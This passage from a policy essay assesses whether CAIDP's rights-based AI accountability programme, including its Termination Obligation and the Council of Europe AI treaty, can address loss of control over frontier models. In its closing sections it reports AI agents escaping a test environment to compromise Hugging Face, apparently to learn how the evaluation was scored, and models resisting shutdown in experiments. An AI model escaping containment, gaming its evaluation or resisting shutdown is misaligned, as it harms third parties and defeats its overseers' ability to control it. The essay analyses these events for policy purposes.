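The nearest evidence is an online and in-person event on "Next Steps on AI Safety", held on 10 May 2024, eleven days before the Seoul summit. The speaker was Stuart Russell, whom CAIDP had cited in its FTC complaint. CAIDP's announcement, *Stuart Russell* (2024), noted that he had proposed to the US Senate a ban on releasing unsafe AI systems. It counted the Bletchley Declaration among the "new efforts to address AI safety" but did not mention the coming summit. It also promised a discussion of fairness as well as safety, so CAIDP's interests had not changed much since the letter to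 Sunak. CAIDP was still writing to Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, and sent its data protection regulator three statements on generative AI between March and June 2024.

CAIDP does not appear to have graded either summit, so the comparison with its 2023 demands that follows is not its own.

The main result of the Seoul summit was a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. According to NCC Group's *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI Development* (2024), 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and elsewhere promised accountable governance, public transparency and measures to reduce the risks of frontier models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. That promise resembles the pre-release stop rule in the Universal Guidelines' memorandum.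 But CAIDP wanted rules that outsiders could enforce, and the Seoul promises left each company to judge its own models.

The governments did better on values at Seoul than at Bletchley. In the Seoul Declaration, published by the UK government, they called for cooperation to protect "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights, fundamental freedoms and privacy". That met CAIDP's third demand in words. Agreement may have been easier because only ten countries and the European Union signed, and China did not. Civil society groups attended, according to Jackson's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), though Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) notes that most meetings were virtual. The governments did not adopt prohibitions or a duty to terminate.

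The French government had warned that safety would be only one of five topics at the Paris summit, Allen reported in *The AI Seoul Summit* after talking to French officials. Safety received even less attention than that. DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that safety had moved to side events, and Scott (2025), in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, concluded that competition had become the "North Star" for lawmakers.

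More countries, including China, signed the final statement than had signed either of its predecessors, but the United States and Britain refused. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* found few concrete actions in the statement. The signatories agreed to launch a platform for public interest AI, pay more attention to AI's environmental impact, and set up a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

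Some of this is closer to CAIDP's fairness agenda than to Bletchley's concern with frontier models. In 2023 CAIDP had complained that safety might push fairness aside. The Paris organisers did reduce the emphasis on safety, but the summit made no progress on bans, contestable decisions or the Termination Obligation. Civil society groups attended but were not reassured. AI Now's two directors were delegates, and their *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* said that companies and governments were setting the terms of the AI race in private conversations outside the summit.

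### The AI treaty

On the second day of the Paris summit, Canada and Japan signed the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. CAIDP has put far more sustained effort into this treaty than into any of the summits.

The Council adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, four days before Seoul. According to the announcement that CAIDP reproduces in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), governments that join must:

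- identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems, from design to decommissioning;
- consider whether a moratorium or ban is necessary for uses that may be incompatible with human rights;
- make someone accountable for harm, and give victims of human rights violations a legal remedy;
- ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system;
- set up independent oversight.

Several of these match what CAIDP asked of Sunak. The provision on bans is weaker than the prohibitions CAIDP wanted, because a government could consider a ban and reject it. The treaty covers the decommissioning of AI systems but doesn't impose anything like the Termination Obligation.

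For more than a year, CAIDP fought over how the Council of Europe's AI treaty would apply to private companies and national security. In January 2023 the negotiators excluded civil society organisations from the drafting group, and CAIDP protested with AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials. It later helped to initiate an open letter to the negotiators, according to the DARE network's *Open letter to Council of Europe's AI Convention negotiators*. The March 2024 version, ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), called for equal coverage of public and private bodies and no blanket exemption for national security or defence.

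They got neither. The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's rules or take "other measures" that serve the same purpose. Norway has chosen to apply the rules, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the European Union will rely on its AI Act. The Council's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, called the separate approach to companies "a significant loophole".

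The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to national security activities, though these must still respect international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) points out that the security exemption depends on the activity, not on who performs it. A private contractor building a surveillance system for an intelligence agency could therefore be exempt too.

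CAIDP was "disappointed" that the Council of Europe's AI treaty did not fully cover private companies, whose systems it thought had the greatest impact, but it still supported the treaty. When the treaty opened for signature in September 2024, Hickok conceded in *Council of Europe Unveils First Global AI Treaty, Garnering Initial Signatories* (2024) that CAIDP had not achieved everything it considered necessary, and urged states to sign and ratify as soon as possible. CAIDP now collects public endorsements through *Endorse the AI Treaty!*, where Russell describes the treaty as "a ground level of agreement" on managing AI. His support does not imply that he thinks the treaty is enough to control frontier models.

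**Signatures and ratifications.** The treaty does not appear close to taking effect. Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, from the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 20 signatories by 15 May 2026, including Britain and the United States. Only the European Union had ratified the treaty, on that same day. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) explains that the treaty takes effect three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council member states. The European Union is not a member state, so on those figures the treaty still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states.

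Once the treaty is in force, governments that have ratified it will owe legal duties to the other parties and have to report to them. The Bletchley and Paris declarations create no such duties, nor do the Seoul commitments, which a company can abandon without breaking the law. But China, which joined both declarations, has not signed the treaty. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for companies and national security to limit the treaty's effect even among those who join.

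The treaty also generally excludes research and development, which probably includes most of a frontier model's training before release. It does cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 might be covered, because they happened during testing. It would be harder to apply the treaty to a model that its developer could no longer control but that had not yet affected anyone outside the laboratory.

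## Can rights-based accountability deal with catastrophic risk?

CAIDP does not seem to have published a full argument for putting a biased loan system and a runaway frontier model under the same law. Its leaders have come close in opinion articles, and its advice to the European Union assumes something of the kind. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Discrimination by AI and loss of control over AI have a common origin. An institution uses a system that nobody independent has assessed and outsiders cannot inspect, and nobody clearly answers for it.
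2. Duties to assess a system, disclose how it works and answer for what it does would therefore reduce both dangers, if regulators or courts can enforce them.
3. An assessment must be able to end in a refusal, and an institution must shut down a running system that people can no longer control.
4. Legislators who impose these duties need not decide which danger is worse.

### One law for both dangers

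Rotenberg has defended the conclusion in his own name. In December 2023 he and Okezue Bell, a Stanford student and AI activist, argued in The Hill's *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI* that Congress did not have to choose between present harms and long-term risk. They blamed its inaction partly on the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety advocates. They wanted Congress to act on a bill requiring impact assessments of automated decisions and on Senator Ed Markey's bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons. They wrote that AI would not become a "civilization-destroying liability" if lawmakers set standards now for discrimination, auditing and transparency. They did not explain how an audit for discrimination would help restrain a system that had escaped control.

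CAIDP made a more concrete attempt in Brussels to address rights violations and catastrophic risk together. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission had experts draft a code of practice to help companies comply. CAIDP asked the drafters to require a risk assessment before deployment for every general-purpose model, and to count "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk. A model that discriminated against millions of people would have come under the same procedure as one that helped to build a weapon. CAIDP counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" in the second draft and asked for firm duties, published risk assessments and independent evaluation instead. By the third draft, CAIDP, which belonged to three of the working groups, thought the text was moving away from transparency and fundamental rights.

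CAIDP got only part of what it wanted. The final code, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have more discretion there.

CAIDP has also raised the subject with other bodies. Its comments to the OECD on AI risks are dated 1 October 2024, the day the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* closed, so they were probably a response to it. In 2025 CAIDP wrote to the G7 in June, the UN General Assembly in September and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights in October. It is also campaigning for the UN Human Rights Council to appoint a special rapporteur on AI and human rights. A rapporteur could investigate abuses and embarrass governments,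 but could not order a company to stop training a model.

The weak point in the argument is its claim that the two dangers have a common origin. A rejected borrower often cannot find out who turned her down or why, so disclosure by a named institution solves much of her problem. When a frontier model escapes control, everyone may know whose model it is and still have no way to stop it. Discrimination in lending is also easier to detect, because an auditor can compare a lender's approval rates across groups of applicants. There is no agreed test for whether a model will stay under control, though legal duties give developers a reason to look for one.

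CAIDP's leaders have sometimes hidden this difference by using terms too broadly. In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) credited Vice President Kamala Harris with drawing attention to the "existential risk" of AI systems used in employment, housing, credit and education. Being wrongly refused any of these can ruin a person's life, but a law that prevents such refusals does not in itself make human extinction less likely.

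### Red lines and superintelligence

Rotenberg also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. Governments have not done so. He signed with his CAIDP title, but CAIDP is not listed among the more than 90 supporting organisations.

The organisers did not commit to any particular red line. Their examples cover both of Rotenberg's concerns, from social scoring and mass surveillance to AI control of nuclear launches and the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. When the call came out, they also proposed a termination principle, which they traced to the Universal Guidelines. It would ban the development of systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. This is stricter than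 the Termination Obligation, because a developer would need a working off-switch before finishing a model.

There is no clear evidence that Rotenberg or CAIDP signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Nor do they appear to have commented on the July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies about pacing development. That statement had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

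This silence does not imply opposition. But a ban on superintelligence differs from most of the rules CAIDP has promoted, which would prohibit particular uses of AI or the release of systems that fail an assessment. A superintelligence ban would apply to a level of ability, whatever the developer intended to do with it.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

Bell and Rotenberg called the choice false, but in the same article in The Hill they complained that talk of catastrophe was "needlessly eclipsing" efforts to fix AI's existing harms. They also thought such talk was drawing funding away from AI ethics groups. If they were right, governments would find it harder to pursue both aims than the argument for shared duties implies.

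Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this complaint. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased people's worry about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about existential risk.

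This experiment is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about discrimination. The sample was large and the researchers assigned the headlines themselves, so they could separate the effect of reading them from the opinions people already held. But they measured reactions to a brief exposure. Years of coverage or a warning from a trusted politician might have a different effect.

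The experiments also cannot show how governments divide their time. A minister has limited time for extinction risk and problems such as biased hiring systems, even if people can worry more about the first without worrying less about the second. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post on LessWrong, treats the result as refuting the distraction claim in general, which is more than the data support. Hoes was more careful in comments published by the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of attention to present problems.

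Evidence about official agendas is thinner. Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University, kept a list of AI bills in Congress. In *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*, Lenhart (2023) identified the new framing of "near-term" and "existential" risks as that year's major shift. Existential risk had therefore reached Congress, but this does not show that bills on discrimination lost support because of it. The summits are mixed evidence. Frontier risk dominated the joint work agreed at Bletchley, but present harms gained little when safety lost its priority in Paris. A better test of crowding out would compare regulators' budgets, staff and caseloads before and after 2023.

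### The Termination Obligation in practice

The Termination Obligation is the part of CAIDP's programme that deals most directly with loss of control. It works only if someone recognises that control has been lost while there is still a way to switch the system off.

Under the Universal Guidelines, the institution that set up a system decides for itself whether it has lost control of it. A company has strong reasons to delay, because admitting this would invite lawsuits and oblige it to shut down an expensive product, perhaps one that hospitals and banks rely on. Randolph and Rotenberg offered a partial remedy in 2024, arguing that national AI safety institutes must be ready to prohibit the deployment of unsafe systems. Governments had set up these institutes to study and test models, so the institutes would need new legal powers, as well as access to models that a company was running only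 inside its own laboratory.

Even an honest company may not notice in time that it is losing control of its AI agents, because control is rarely lost all at once. A developer may be able to stop its agents but not know what they are doing, or it may know what they are doing but fail to predict what they will do next. A regulator would have to decide which of these counts as a loss of control.

The same article contains a more workable trigger. Guidance from the White House budget office under President Biden required federal agencies to stop using AI systems that affected safety or rights if the systems did not meet minimum practices. An inspector could check an agency's records to see whether it had tested a system, and could order a shutdown without first proving that anyone had lost control of it. The guidance applied only to the government's own use of AI, and the Trump administration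 replaced it in 2025. But lawmakers could apply the same design to frontier developers by requiring them to suspend any model whose monitoring or shutdown controls had failed an inspection.

Cutting the power to the developer's own computers may not be enough to shut down a model that has copied itself elsewhere or interferes with attempts to stop it. A civil society article on the OECD's AI website, arguing for enforceable red lines, notes that models have already "resisted shutdown or modification". Most of the known examples come from experiments, and a model that disobeys a shutdown instruction in a test may still be unable to prevent someone from cutting its power. But these examples make it unwise to assume that an off-switch will work.

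The obligation is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. The developer can take down its own download page but cannot delete the copies. As worded, the condition for shutdown might also never be met even though nobody can recall the model, because each user, including one planning a cyberattack, may have perfect control over their own copy.

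For published weights, then, the decision that matters comes before release. The 2018 memorandum's rule against proceeding with a project that poses substantial risks would be more useful at that stage than the Termination Obligation. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) applies even earlier, demanding review before development for highly autonomous systems whose controllability is not obvious. It also rules out designs that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes a coalition that includes unions, churches and the Future of Life Institute, but its partial list of supporters does not mention CAIDP.

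A poll for the campaign suggests that voters would accept such rules. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that 83% of 1,004 likely voters agreed that powerful AI systems must have shutdown mechanisms. Respondents also supported protection from a present harm, with 73% wanting children protected from manipulative AI. Since 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, at least 42% wanted both. However, the campaign chose the wording, and hardly anyone opposes a shutdown mechanism when a pollster does not mention its drawbacks.

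Earlier duties have a drawback, because a regulator must judge a model before anyone can observe much of what it does. Randolph and Rotenberg want impact assessments to have a "go/no go" outcome, which they say is routine for environmental assessments. The comparison is weak in the United States, where the main federal environmental law requires agencies to study a project's consequences but does not forbid them to go ahead with a harmful one. Their example of car safety is also of limited help, since American manufacturers certify their own cars, which is close to the arrangement CAIDP dislikes in AI. The example of lawn darts doesn't help much either, because the US government banned them in 1988, after children had died. A regulator could learn from those deaths and prevent more, but could not do that after an extinction.

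### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI, lists the incident among several containment failures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that summer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

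OpenAI had not released these agents to customers. They were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, the sort of test a regulator would want to see before allowing a release. The harm arose during this test, so a rule that applied only from deployment would have come too late. CAIDP could answer that assessment should be independent, but an outside evaluator can also lose control of a test. The evaluation needed its own safety rules, including limits on what the agents could reach and a person with authority to stop them.

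The Termination Obligation might have made no difference either, since nothing suggests that OpenAI had lost the ability to switch off its agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another. A company that believed its agents were isolated would have seen no reason to act on a duty to shut them down.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case goes ahead, the court can make OpenAI hand over internal records, which the state can use to find out who knew about the danger and what they did about it. A ruling against the company could lead to penalties or court-ordered changes, and would clarify what counts as reasonable care for other laboratories. OpenAI may argue that nobody could have predicted what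 the agents did. The next company will find that defence harder to use, because every frontier developer has had notice of the danger since July.

Accountability law often improves safety this way, with a court examining one accident and companies taking precautions against the next. But the state filed its suit four months after the break-in, which is quick for litigation and far too slow for an attack that is still spreading. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so a developer that might cause a trillion dollars of harm, but could pay only a tenth of it, has too little financial reason to prevent the rest. Governments could require insurance or make executives personally liable, but neither would help if a catastrophe left no functioning court.

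### Technical limits and company interests

Many people who work on catastrophic risk think rights-based accountability lacks the necessary technical measures. They argue that an engineer cannot use a right to an explanation to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it is being watched. They want governments to concentrate on testing for dangerous abilities and setting limits that developers may not cross. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have already published thresholds at which they would consider the risks of their systems unacceptable, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

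CAIDP's best reply is that a threshold doesn't restrain companies until someone can enforce it. Rights law cannot provide the measurement, but it can require a company to run the test, publish the result and accept an outsider's verdict. The AI Act already combines the two approaches by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This measure is crude because a model below the threshold can also be dangerous, but it lets officials impose duties before an injured person comes forward.

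It is harder to decide whether to release a model when no reliable test exists. The model will be blocked if the developer must prove it is safe, but allowed if the regulator must prove it is dangerous. The superintelligence statement puts the burden on developers. CAIDP leaned the same way when it asked the FTC to halt GPT releases pending independent assessment, but it has not said how much evidence of control a frontier developer should have to produce. Without such a standard, it is unclear how an assessor should choose between "go" and "no go".

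Other critics distrust the warnings of catastrophe. An essay in Undark argues that it costs AI companies far less to draw attention to a hypothetical threat than to repair the harm their products are already doing. The AI Now Institute's Sarah Myers West had made a similar complaint about the pause letter. A company that talks about future superintelligence can appear responsible, make its product sound powerful and postpone an argument about its use of copyrighted work.

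The suspicion is reasonable, but a company's motive for giving a warning does not determine whether the warning is true. The essay also said there was no obvious path from today's models to an AI that could evade every effort to contain it. That position is harder to defend after the 2026 containment failures, although agents that escaped one test environment are still far from being able to escape all control.

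Whether catastrophic framing helps the companies depends largely on the rules that follow from it. Companies can make voluntary promises without giving up much. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the call for enforceable red lines, which would bind his employer if governments adopted them. The Pro-Human declaration would go further by imposing criminal penalties on executives responsible for catastrophic harm, which the industry has little reason to want. The critics have a better case about expensive compliance. OpenAI or Google could more easily afford the risk assessments that CAIDP proposes for every general-purpose model than a small competitor could, so the requirement could strengthen the companies it was meant to restrain. A regulator could reduce that advantage by requiring only a short initial check for weaker models and reserving the costly independent tests for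 frontier AI.
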